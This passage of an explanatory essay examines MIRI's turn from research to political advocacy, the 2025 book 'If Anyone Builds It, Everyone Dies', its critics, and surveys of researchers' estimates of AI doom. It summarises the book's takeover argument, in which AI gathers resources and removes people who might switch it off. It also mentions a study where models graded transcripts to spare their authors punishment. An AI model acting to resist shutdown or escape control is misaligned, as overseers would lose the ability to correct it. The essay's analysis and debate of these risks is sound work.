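MIRI's policy researchers later argued for a halt without relying on near-certainty of doom. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several ways that governments might handle AI. In one, countries regulate it as lightly as they do today. In others, they sabotage each other's projects, or one country tries to take control of AI development worldwide. The researchers concluded that every path except building an off switch and halting appeared to carry an "unacceptable risk" of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% could easily agree, although she might think the risks of enforcing a halt were unacceptable too.

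### Refusing to soften the message

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) explained how it would try to persuade people that the major powers should shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Lawmakers usually reach agreement by compromise, and MIRI thought a compromise on AI would be too weak to save anyone. It believed lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

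MIRI therefore mainly wanted to reach policymakers, their staff and the advisers they trust, especially people with national security experience. It also wanted to reach voters, because elected politicians try to please them. It didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and didn't think it needed to. It still wanted to debate technical people, partly because they could hold it to a high standard.

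MIRI's communications team divided its output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books and websites, should stay useful for years. Wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, responds to the news. The team imagined someone hearing about AI risk on a talk show, looking up MIRI's website or a book, and then following MIRI on social media, where she would see regular reminders.

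Several people had advised MIRI's team to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. It refused for three reasons. Many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and MIRI said many of their staff privately shared its views but softened them in public. It thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and would recognise plain speaking. Finally, it didn't think a softened message could motivate governments to do anything as drastic as it wanted.

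The first reason suggests that newcomers hear less pessimism than researchers feel, whereas Yudkowsky's critics had complained that sceptics stayed quiet. Both could be true in different places, since a policy organisation may play down its fears to politicians while a beginner on LessWrong hides her doubts. But MIRI gave no figures, and someone who privately agrees that the danger is serious may still think doom is far from certain.

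MIRI also said it would not organise protests, although some of its staff attended them, or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous either, because his limited time and energy were already limiting its work, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

### What became of the research staff

MIRI's longest-running research team, which studied the mathematics of how an intelligent agent reasons and makes decisions, left the organisation in 2024. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described itself as having a communications team and a governance team, and said it also supported "a small amount" of alignment research. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who had spent much of the year promoting their book.

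MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for running the organisation. Most of the money labelled "research" was for the governance team. MIRI had held its first fundraiser in six years, partly to find out whether donors would support the new strategy. The target was $6 million, and donors gave just over $1.8 million, which was supplemented by $1.6 million in matching funds.

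The governance team studies how countries could stop AI development and check that others had stopped. It began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. Later it drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The team also briefs officials and comments on planned regulations. MIRI wanted the team to turn this work into detailed proposals that politicians could use immediately.

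In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers comment daily on AI news. They cover jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, hoping that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to listen to MIRI about long-term danger. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference that summer. By December, MIRI's latest publications included a memo predicting that AI agents will soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, and another collecting signs that China is willing to cooperate on AI.

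### Supporters and critics of the change

Many EA Forum users welcomed the new strategy. One called it "rational, timely, humble" and agreed that if researchers couldn't speed up alignment, people had to slow down AI. But this supporter wondered whether MIRI's staff, probably hired for their technical skill, could do political work.

A critic expected MIRI to gain little political influence but to succeed at "dissuading people from doing technical research". The critic noticed that most of the approving comments came from people who probably had no political power but might have helped solve the technical problem. It would be a real loss if many newcomers gave up research because MIRI had, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that they were.

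One MIRI staff member also disagreed, in a note published with the strategy. They supported a short-term push for regulation, but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that it should hire more people to run experiments. They expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by giving AI companies and government scientists solid technical evidence than by hoping for major new laws.

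Others questioned the pessimism behind the change. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post worried that MIRI had become too attached to its own way of thinking about AI and concluded that further efforts were doomed. Scientists have sometimes made sudden progress on problems that looked hopeless, so a bleak situation now is only weak evidence that it will stay bleak. Under the post about MIRI's communications strategy, a critic raised Yudkowsky's forecasting record, as Garfinkel had, and added that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI. This record is a good reason to doubt his confidence about how AI will develop, but it matters less for the policy team's weaker claim that the risk is unacceptable.

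People outside MIRI have since argued for advocacy without relying on its estimate. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, points out that in 2023 the AI industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society groups did. The post argues that extra effort does more good through advocacy than research because policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks, an argument that someone with a moderate P(doom) could accept.

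### From open problems to a demand

A student who discovered MIRI in the 2010s found unsolved problems to work on. MIRI ran workshops for researchers from different fields and paid for local groups around the world to study its questions. One was how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. The student could work on this while thinking doom was unlikely, and other mathematicians could check her proofs.

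A visitor to MIRI's website in 2026 reads that superintelligence will cause human extinction by default and that survival depends on delaying it. She can ask her political representatives to support a halt, or tell her friends and family about the danger. Both are useful if MIRI is right, but she learns little from them about whether it is. In December 2024, MIRI described the case for its new strategy as "a lot simpler and less technical" than the old one, so more people can understand it, but they have fewer details to check.

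The contrast isn't complete, because MIRI still publishes long explanations of its reasons, and its governance researchers mentor beginners and offer them questions to study. Outsiders also couldn't fully inspect its old research, since MIRI kept most of the work it began in 2017 private. But Soares could at least judge that work by its results and announce that it had failed.

Advocates can measure how many people they persuade, but they could persuade just as many with an estimate that was too high. In its June 2026 newsletter, for example, MIRI reported that a clip of a talk by Soares had gone viral and that a survey had compared the audience's views on AI risk before and after the talk. Neither result helps newcomers judge whether Soares's estimate of the risk is accurate. They may also hear few doubts from MIRI's communications staff, because in 2024 MIRI was looking for writers who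 already shared its perspective. MIRI's plan to keep debating technical critics is a better safeguard against an estimate that is too high.

Some people adopted MIRI's new strategy because they trusted MIRI. One LessWrong reader had refused to help with a book explaining AI safety to the public, fearing that wider awareness would speed up AI. Duleba told the reader in 2023 that ordinary people were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and that it was "time to freak them out". The reader replied that if MIRI had changed its mind, "of course I will defer", and offered to help others follow its advice. The reader also admitted to still being "confused and apprehensive".

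## The 2025 book and the campaign as a source of high estimates

MIRI took its message to the general public with a 272-page book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote the book to explain to people who knew nothing about AI safety why they expected everyone to die. The "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence, an AI that can outthink all of humanity. They claim that if any company or group builds one using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they aren't exaggerating.

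The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, so it isn't a P(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, and they think people can still prevent it, so a reader can accept their claim without having a high P(doom). Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says he, Yudkowsky and Soares predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He dislikes the term P(doom) partly because it combines the two into one number.

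### The argument for a lay reader

The forecaster Peter Wildeford laid out the book's reasoning step by step in a review. Harms quotes it in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, his reply to a different reviewer:

1. AI will eventually outdo people at everything. Chess and Go programs didn't stop improving when they reached human level.
2. Developers don't design an AI's mind. They grow it by gradient descent and don't understand the result well enough to choose its values.
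3. An AI trained to be capable will develop goals of its own as a side effect, and these won't match what people value.
4. Nearly any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and to remove people who might switch it off.
5. People get only one chance to do this correctly. Wildeford compares it to coaching a high-school student to protect a computer from the US National Security Agency on the first attempt.
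6. A superintelligence built by any foreseeable method will therefore almost certainly kill everyone, however careful and well-meaning its makers are.

Yudkowsky had made most of these points in his 2022 list, but he wrote it for people who already knew the basic ideas. The book explains them with parables and examples. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes this as welcome, because Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI had mostly been scattered through more than a million words of older essays.

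The authors also rely less on a sudden leap in ability. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to Harms, the authors chose an AI that can't improve itself much until people have already lost control, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a leap. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* agrees that they tried to move closer to mainstream AI researchers, but finds that they still sound as if they think in their old terms.

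MIRI tried and failed to design an AI that accepts correction. The effort included workshops at which mathematicians, one of them an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found no good approach. The book's online supplement describes this, but the book does not, which is an important omission for newcomers. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book, calls the omission a mistake because readers will wonder why the authors are so confident.

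Harms attributes the authors' pessimism to their many years of searching unsuccessfully for solutions. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors "is making an error", because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from a single book. By this standard, a newcomer who jumps to 99% after reading it is more confident than its arguments justify. The rest of her confidence probably comes from trusting the authors.

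Yudkowsky and Soares call for the worldwide halt that MIRI was already seeking. They suggest that international monitoring might begin with anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, which would cost over $200,000. They ask journalists and ordinary citizens to press their leaders for a halt, and readers who aren't fully convinced to support at least preparing the means to stop later.

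### From reader to newcomer

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it came second on Apple Books' nonfiction chart in Britain. MIRI gave no sales figure in its December 2025 account of the launch, but reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

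More people probably came across the argument through interviews. MIRI (2025) lists appearances on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and on the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. It reports "millions" of views in total, but does not report how many people watched to the end or had already heard the argument.

Journalists disagreed sharply about the book. Marcus's *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* contrasted the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the book the most important of the decade, with the *New York Times*, which likened it to Scientology. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Some reviewers also relayed MIRI's earlier writing. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review for the national security site Lawfare, opened with the "dignity" essay of April 2022, so readers who had never visited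 LessWrong learned of the essay from the review.

A few readers are known to have looked further into AI risk after reading the book. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who hadn't thought much about AI risk, bought the book after reading Scott Alexander's review, and then went to LessWrong to see what others thought. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, tried to reach such readers with a web page, *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, which offers them a newsletter and an introductory textbook.

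MIRI's donations are the best numerical evidence that the campaign brought in new supporters. About 350 people gave to its December 2025 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and 195 of them had never given before. These new donors gave 38% of the $1.8 million that came from individuals, or about $3,500 each on average. Early in 2026, MIRI received another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. But MIRI doesn't say how many of the new donors had read the book. Some may have been long-standing sympathizers who had no earlier occasion to give, since MIRI hadn't held a fundraiser in a long time.

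MIRI's governance team also planned to mentor more junior researchers. MIRI's reports on the campaign don't include a count of the readers who applied to mentoring programmes, joined a reading group, took a course or volunteered for a campaign group. Some probably did, since the book sold well and directs readers towards action, but the number could be in the dozens or the thousands. Course organisers could help by asking applicants what first interested them in AI risk and what they think the chance of doom is.

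For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and help other people warn their own audiences. It had noticed that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust. This is sensible campaigning, but it could start a deference cascade if audiences don't realise that the presenters got the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Whether the message changes people's estimates

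Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, tested the message at a public event there on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

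Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption makes the question closer to the book's conditional claim than to an ordinary P(doom). Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

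| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

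The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates how persuasive the talk was. People answered in ranges, and the median moved up by one range, which is 20 points in the middle of the scale. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people gave the same answer before and after the talk. Nearly all of the rise came from people who had heard little or a moderate amount about the subject beforehand. Those who had heard a little also gained the most confidence in their answers, at 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

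The audience's initial estimate may be more revealing than how much it changed. Before Soares spoke, the audience's estimates averaged 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The questions, dates and answer formats differed, but a public talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title also tends to attract people who are already worried. If this self-selection accounts for even half of the gap between the two means, it contributed more than twice as much to the audience's final estimate as the event did.

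The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed after an hour of thinking about AI with a different speaker. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and people may have felt they ought to report more concern after listening to him. Kestin and Soares didn't report asking them again weeks later. The study also can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of deference to him, because the audience heard his reasons and saw how sure he was at the same time. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same text to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one who wrote it and how confident he is.

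Earlier studies of similar messages point the same way. *Paper Summary*, an EA Forum post, describes ten surveys, each of 50 Americans and Dutch people. Participants answered questions before and after an article or video about AI risk. Between 26% and 64% became more aware of the risk by the study's measure, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. But the researchers counted everyone whose answer fell or stayed the same as unaffected. People's answers vary a little even when nothing has persuaded them, so some of those increases would have happened anyway.

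*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, though only 21% said "much more". Participants judged their own change of mind, which is weaker evidence than separate answers given before and after, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

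These results make it likely that MIRI's message raises some newcomers' estimates, at least for a few hours. None of them shows that it makes ordinary readers nearly certain of doom. At Harvard, the largest average increase in any group was only 12 points.

### Whether there is really only one chance

Several of the book's sharpest critics also think AI could kill everyone, including Clara Collier, who reviewed it for the magazine *Asterisk*. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she disputed the step from "AI will become superhuman" to "people get one chance". She thought this step made sense only if AI leaps so far ahead that nothing learned from earlier systems still applies, and she found only two sentences about such a leap in the introduction. If AI improves steadily, she argued, people will have more than one try.

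She also noticed that the conclusion had stayed the same even though the evidence had changed completely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it instead of designing it. But Yudkowsky also expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. She advised newcomers to read his old blog posts instead of the book, because they at least contain the real argument.

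Harms replied that the number of chances doesn't depend on speed. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they may still have only one chance to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Researchers can learn something from weaker AIs, but a failed takeover attempt doesn't give them experience with an AI that can succeed.

Harms is right that some AI will be the first able to defeat humanity, however slowly it arrives. But Collier's objection still counts against near-certainty because, as Christiano argued in 2022, people can learn from experiments before the critical try. To justify near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that practice on weaker AIs will hardly help.

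Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, found the same gap. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he was sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he expects it to arrive after the world has lived with powerful AI for some time and researchers are used to seeing their systems cause unintended harm. Yudkowsky and Soares believe these differences won't save anyone, and he complained that they barely defend this.

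William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, saw hope in the same period because he thought people could use each generation of AI to help align the next, slightly stronger one. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that slower progress would help, but only in the way that having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold. In his view, the field doesn't yet understand the problem well enough to benefit much from extra time.

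MacAskill wasn't satisfied, and asked how anyone can be sure that today's work, if merely insufficient, will stay insufficient with help from advanced AI and more time gained by other safety measures. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and wanted to try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow the most dangerous phase of AI development. Bensinger had also argued that MacAskill's optimism rested on several shaky assumptions, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. MacAskill pointed out that the book does not argue for 10%.

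The exchange also showed how easily the quarrel over certainty can hide agreement about policy. Bensinger had thought MacAskill was telling governments to sit back and let the race continue. MacAskill denied this and said he favoured having the option to monitor computing power. Bensinger later told Shlegeris that such agreement mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was nearer 20% or certainty. Shlegeris answered that the authors had chosen to put the stronger claim at the centre of their book.

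### A critic who multiplied his way to 2.6%

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument into five points at which disaster might be averted. Each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed:

| How people might escape | His estimate | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
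| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch a dangerous AI and ban the technology in time | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He thought even 2.6% was an insane risk to take and encouraged readers to work on alignment. Harms praised him for that but accused him of the multi-stage fallacy. If ordinary training fails, for example, alignment is probably harder than he believed, so he should become more pessimistic about every later step. If he then cut the chance that better methods work to 40%, the chance of a timely ban to 30% and the chance that AI can't win to 10%, his total would rise from 2.6% to about 10%, which is still far from certainty.

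Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagreed most about ordinary training. Bentham's Bulldog argued that companies reward AI for behaviour people like, and that the resulting systems have been friendly. Harms thought those systems look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage. He also argued that training on people's approval teaches an AI to please them, so an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

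Part of the gap between 2.6% and "everyone dies" exists because they answer different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares talk only about a superintelligence built with roughly current methods. A ban or a new kind of alignment would mean that nobody had built "it". On that strict reading, only two of the five escapes contradict the title, that ordinary training works and that AI can't win. By his own numbers, the chance that both fail is about 24%. He still disagrees strongly with them, but by much less than 2.6% suggests.

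### Scott Alexander and the takeover story

Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though he was less certain of its main claim than the authors are. He objected to the story of Sable, which he thought sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". The LessWrong writer who defends the title replied that the authors had used only technologies that already exist in some form, and that Sable's growth roughly follows current trends. The writer thinks any honest picture of the future looks strange, because either a long trend of growth stops for no clear reason or it continues beyond what anyone can intuitively grasp.

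Collier thought parts of the story were plausible but singled out its tiny molecular machines "with the strength of diamond", an idea Yudkowsky has favoured since long before modern AI. The story can show a reader what losing control might look like, but it doesn't make that outcome more probable, and vivid stories often feel more likely than they are.

Changing Lanes' newsletter piece *Book Review* disputed an earlier step in the argument, complaining that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, its writer admitted that a recent Anthropic report might support the book. In the report's test, AI models graded transcripts positively about 74% of the time when a bad grade meant that the transcript's author would be "punished", but only 3% of the time when a good grade meant punishment. This is some evidence that AI systems act on preferences.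 It is weaker evidence that those preferences will be deadly, because reluctance to get others punished is hardly an alien goal.

### A title without "probably"

In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agreed with the book's claim, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". Much of the dispute over the book's honesty is about whether that word belongs there.

*The title is reasonable* rejects the charge that the book's title is exaggerated, because Yudkowsky and Soares have said for years that they literally believe what it says. In their online supplement, they deny that the title expresses complete certainty. They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend raise a vial of poison and shouts, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" A miracle cure might save the friend, but nobody would stop to mention it.

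The comparison works if everyone agrees that the vial contains poison, but experts dispute whether superintelligence would be deadly. A commenter under the same essay on LessWrong thought it was unreasonable to claim a chance of doom above 98%, but that a claim of more than 20% was easy to defend and enough to justify many of the book's conclusions. The commenter worried that the higher claim made the authors' position easy to attack. Shlegeris complained that the authors often state a careful version of their claim, which applies only to today's techniques, but elsewhere imply that everyone will die whatever methods people use.

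A review in Arc also questioned the authors' candour. It says they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, perhaps built by more intelligent descendants of today's humans, but play this down to attract a broad coalition. Their view doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, but some of the people they hope to recruit might want to know about it.

Critics also fear that such certainty drives away people who could help. MacAskill recalled urging a potential donor to start giving to AI safety, someone who could have doubled charitable spending in the field. The person took AI takeover very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was largely to blame. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in AI, endorsed the book, as did former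 directors at the White House National Security Council, and members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced them.

Readers reacted to the book differently. The blogger cipher writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review Part 2* that he found the arguments in the early chapters simplistic but changed his mind as he read further. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that the book lacked a detailed account of how modern AI works and why experts are worried. Two reviews can't establish which reaction is more common.

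According to Collier, most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI, and many think useful work is possible now. A newcomer who sees only the book's title learns what two researchers believe, but not how unusual their confidence is. Shlegeris considers this a minor drawback. He would rather people read the book and absorb some mistakes than never encounter a serious argument about AI risk, and he knows of nothing half as good at explaining the basic case to the public. He still advises readers to skip the last part.

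## What surveys show about newer and established researchers

Surveys can provide a rough check on Collier's claim that most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI. It is harder to find out whether the founders raised newcomers' estimates, because a single survey shows only what people believe when they answer. Sala surveyed Conjecture's staff only once, for example, so the answers couldn't show whether they already held their views when they were hired or were persuaded afterwards.

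### What would show that the estimates spread

To test whether the founders raise newcomers' estimates, a survey would have to ask newcomers and established researchers the same question, then return to the same people every year, including those who had left the field. It would also have to record what each person had read and whom they trusted. If the founders do have this effect, people who read Yudkowsky first should end up closer to his view than similar people who read Christiano first.

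The organiser of an introductory course could test part of this. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in the first week and a more hopeful researcher's case in the second. The other half would read them in the opposite order. Everyone would estimate the chance of doom before the course, after each text and a year later. Because the order was random, a gap between the halves after the first week would come from the texts, and the estimates a year later would show whether it lasted.

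The organiser should also ask respondents for both their inside view and their all-things-considered view. A commenter on a 2021 survey suggested this and predicted that the all-things-considered answers would lie closer together. If newcomers defer to the founders, their all-things-considered views should also be closer to the founders' estimates than their inside views are.

Estimates of doom vary widely. In a 2026 survey of people who lead the field, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 24 percentage points. With that much variation, such a study would need about 90 newcomers and 90 established researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points.

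No published survey seems to compare the P(doom) of newcomers to AI safety with that of established researchers in the field, so the evidence is indirect.

### The field before the 2022 essays

The most useful baseline is a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in May 2021, eleven months before the "dignity" essay. According to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he invited about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He approached MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but no respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

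Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to fall far short of its potential. The first was how likely this was to happen because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. He suggested comparing our future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on safety for 200 years before AGI arrived. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The second was how likely it was to happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, while another answered 98% and 96%.

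In a later discussion, Bensinger broke down the answers to the second question by employer:

| Employer | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Another named organisation | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| Not stated | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

Without the five MIRI researchers, the overall mean would have fallen to about 35%, so most of the worry came from people who didn't give MIRI as their employer. OpenAI's staff averaged 21%, about a quarter of MIRI's figure. People who didn't name an employer gave higher estimates than those who named one other than MIRI, perhaps because some of them worked at MIRI or because pessimists were less willing to identify themselves.

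Bensinger warned against drawing strong conclusions from the survey. He had decided to run it after arguing on the EA Forum against an analysis that gave some AI disasters a low probability. Respondents who had followed the argument may have kept their estimates too close to figures they had already seen there. They may also have wanted to please him, since they knew he thought the risk was high. Many added that their answers were uncertain or unstable.

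Respondents also understood the questions differently, since the future could be much worse than it might have been even if no one died. One person who answered 50% to the second question said 15% would be closer on a narrower reading. The person who answered 96% would have said 85% if the question left out disasters caused by developers who didn't care what their AI did.

A second survey from 2021 shows how much such details matter. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 75 people for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%, much lower than in Bensinger's survey, even though their question included deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett approached more small organisations than Bensinger did, and only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in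 his survey. Their respondents also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look more normal.

Two surveys of overlapping groups in the same year produced medians of 10% and 30%. A similar change from one year to the next could come entirely from differences in how the questions were worded and who was invited.

Even people close to the field misjudged what its researchers believed. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 who replied did. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, an EA Forum reader guessed too low, expecting a median of 6% for the first question, less than a third of the actual figure. A newcomer asking these two people in early 2021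 what researchers believed could have got very different answers.

Many researchers were evidently worried well before Yudkowsky wrote his bluntest essays, so those essays can't have caused all of the field's pessimism. But the founders may have influenced people earlier, since Yudkowsky had been writing about AI for more than two decades by 2021. Repeating the survey in 2023 could have shown whether the same people became more pessimistic after the essays, but Bensinger described the survey as a one-off.

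### Leaders of the field in 2026

The closest thing to a follow-up is a survey from February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees beforehand for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

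These figures are not quite P(doom), because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the wider effects of new technology, such as nuclear war. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. In an EA Forum poll, about four in five of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom.

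The 2026 median and mean both lie between those of the two 2021 surveys. Between 2021 and 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares published their most pessimistic texts, MIRI began a public campaign and AI became far more capable, but there is no clear sign that established researchers as a group moved towards near-certainty. The surveys could have missed a moderate change, because they asked different people different questions. The 2026 question covered more causes of disaster, which would raise the answers, but it stopped at 2100, which would lower them.

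One EA Forum commenter objected that the survey's organisers had mostly invited people who shared the outlook of one circle, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation and Trajan House. The commenter guessed that this circle accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos by some of the circle's most influential members. The commenter thought the survey was useful but mostly amplified people who already had a lot of influence.

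An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards this circle and considered that fair for a meeting about existential risk. But they didn't think the memos had strongly influenced the answers. The organisers had started ranking the memos by attendees' votes soon after launch, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser mainly concluded that leaders hold a wide range of views.

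Another critic saw MIRI and the campaigners for a pause as separate from this circle. If the organisers invited too few of them, the survey understated how common very high estimates are. But a different commenter pointed out that people who think the risk is small seldom become leaders in AI safety, so the survey may also have missed low estimates. The survey is therefore better evidence of how widely leaders disagree than of their average estimate.

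### What newcomers have reported

Surveys of newcomers have mostly asked about careers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes answers from 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The large majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, but the analysis includes no estimates of doom from them. It also covers an early 2021 survey by the group AI Safety Support, which asked people interested in AI safety what information and help they lacked. A person involved in that survey guessed that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. These newcomers could have learned the founders' arguments from videos like his without reading the founders' own work.

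The organisers of the Alignment Jams, short research competitions open to beginners, collected more relevant data. In a comment on the analysis, they said they had surveyed participants' attitudes before and after the first two events. They had also asked 70 people which arguments had converted them to worrying about AI, and run another survey that included P(doom). They offered to share the answers privately. The published result from one event is that participants' average estimate of their chance of working on alignment rose by 12.5%, which doesn't show whether they became more pessimistic. The answers about what converted people could show how often newcomers named Yudkowsky or Soares.

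AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers reached many newcomers, and most respondents were under 30. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But the published results don't include P(doom) estimates, and someone can support a pause with a P(doom) of 10% or 90%. AE Studio released the anonymous answers and a tool for filtering them, so other researchers can compare newer and more experienced respondents on the questions it asked.

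The best available figure for junior people comes from a survey in which participants forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

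At the 2026 summit, about three-quarters of the leaders put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 14% or more. By this rough measure, the junior forecasters were about as worried as the leaders. The comparison is weak because the questions differed, the forecasters chose to take part, and they may not have been new to AI safety. It also can't show whether more of the junior forecasters than the leaders gave estimates above 90%, as a newcomer who had adopted Yudkowsky's view would.

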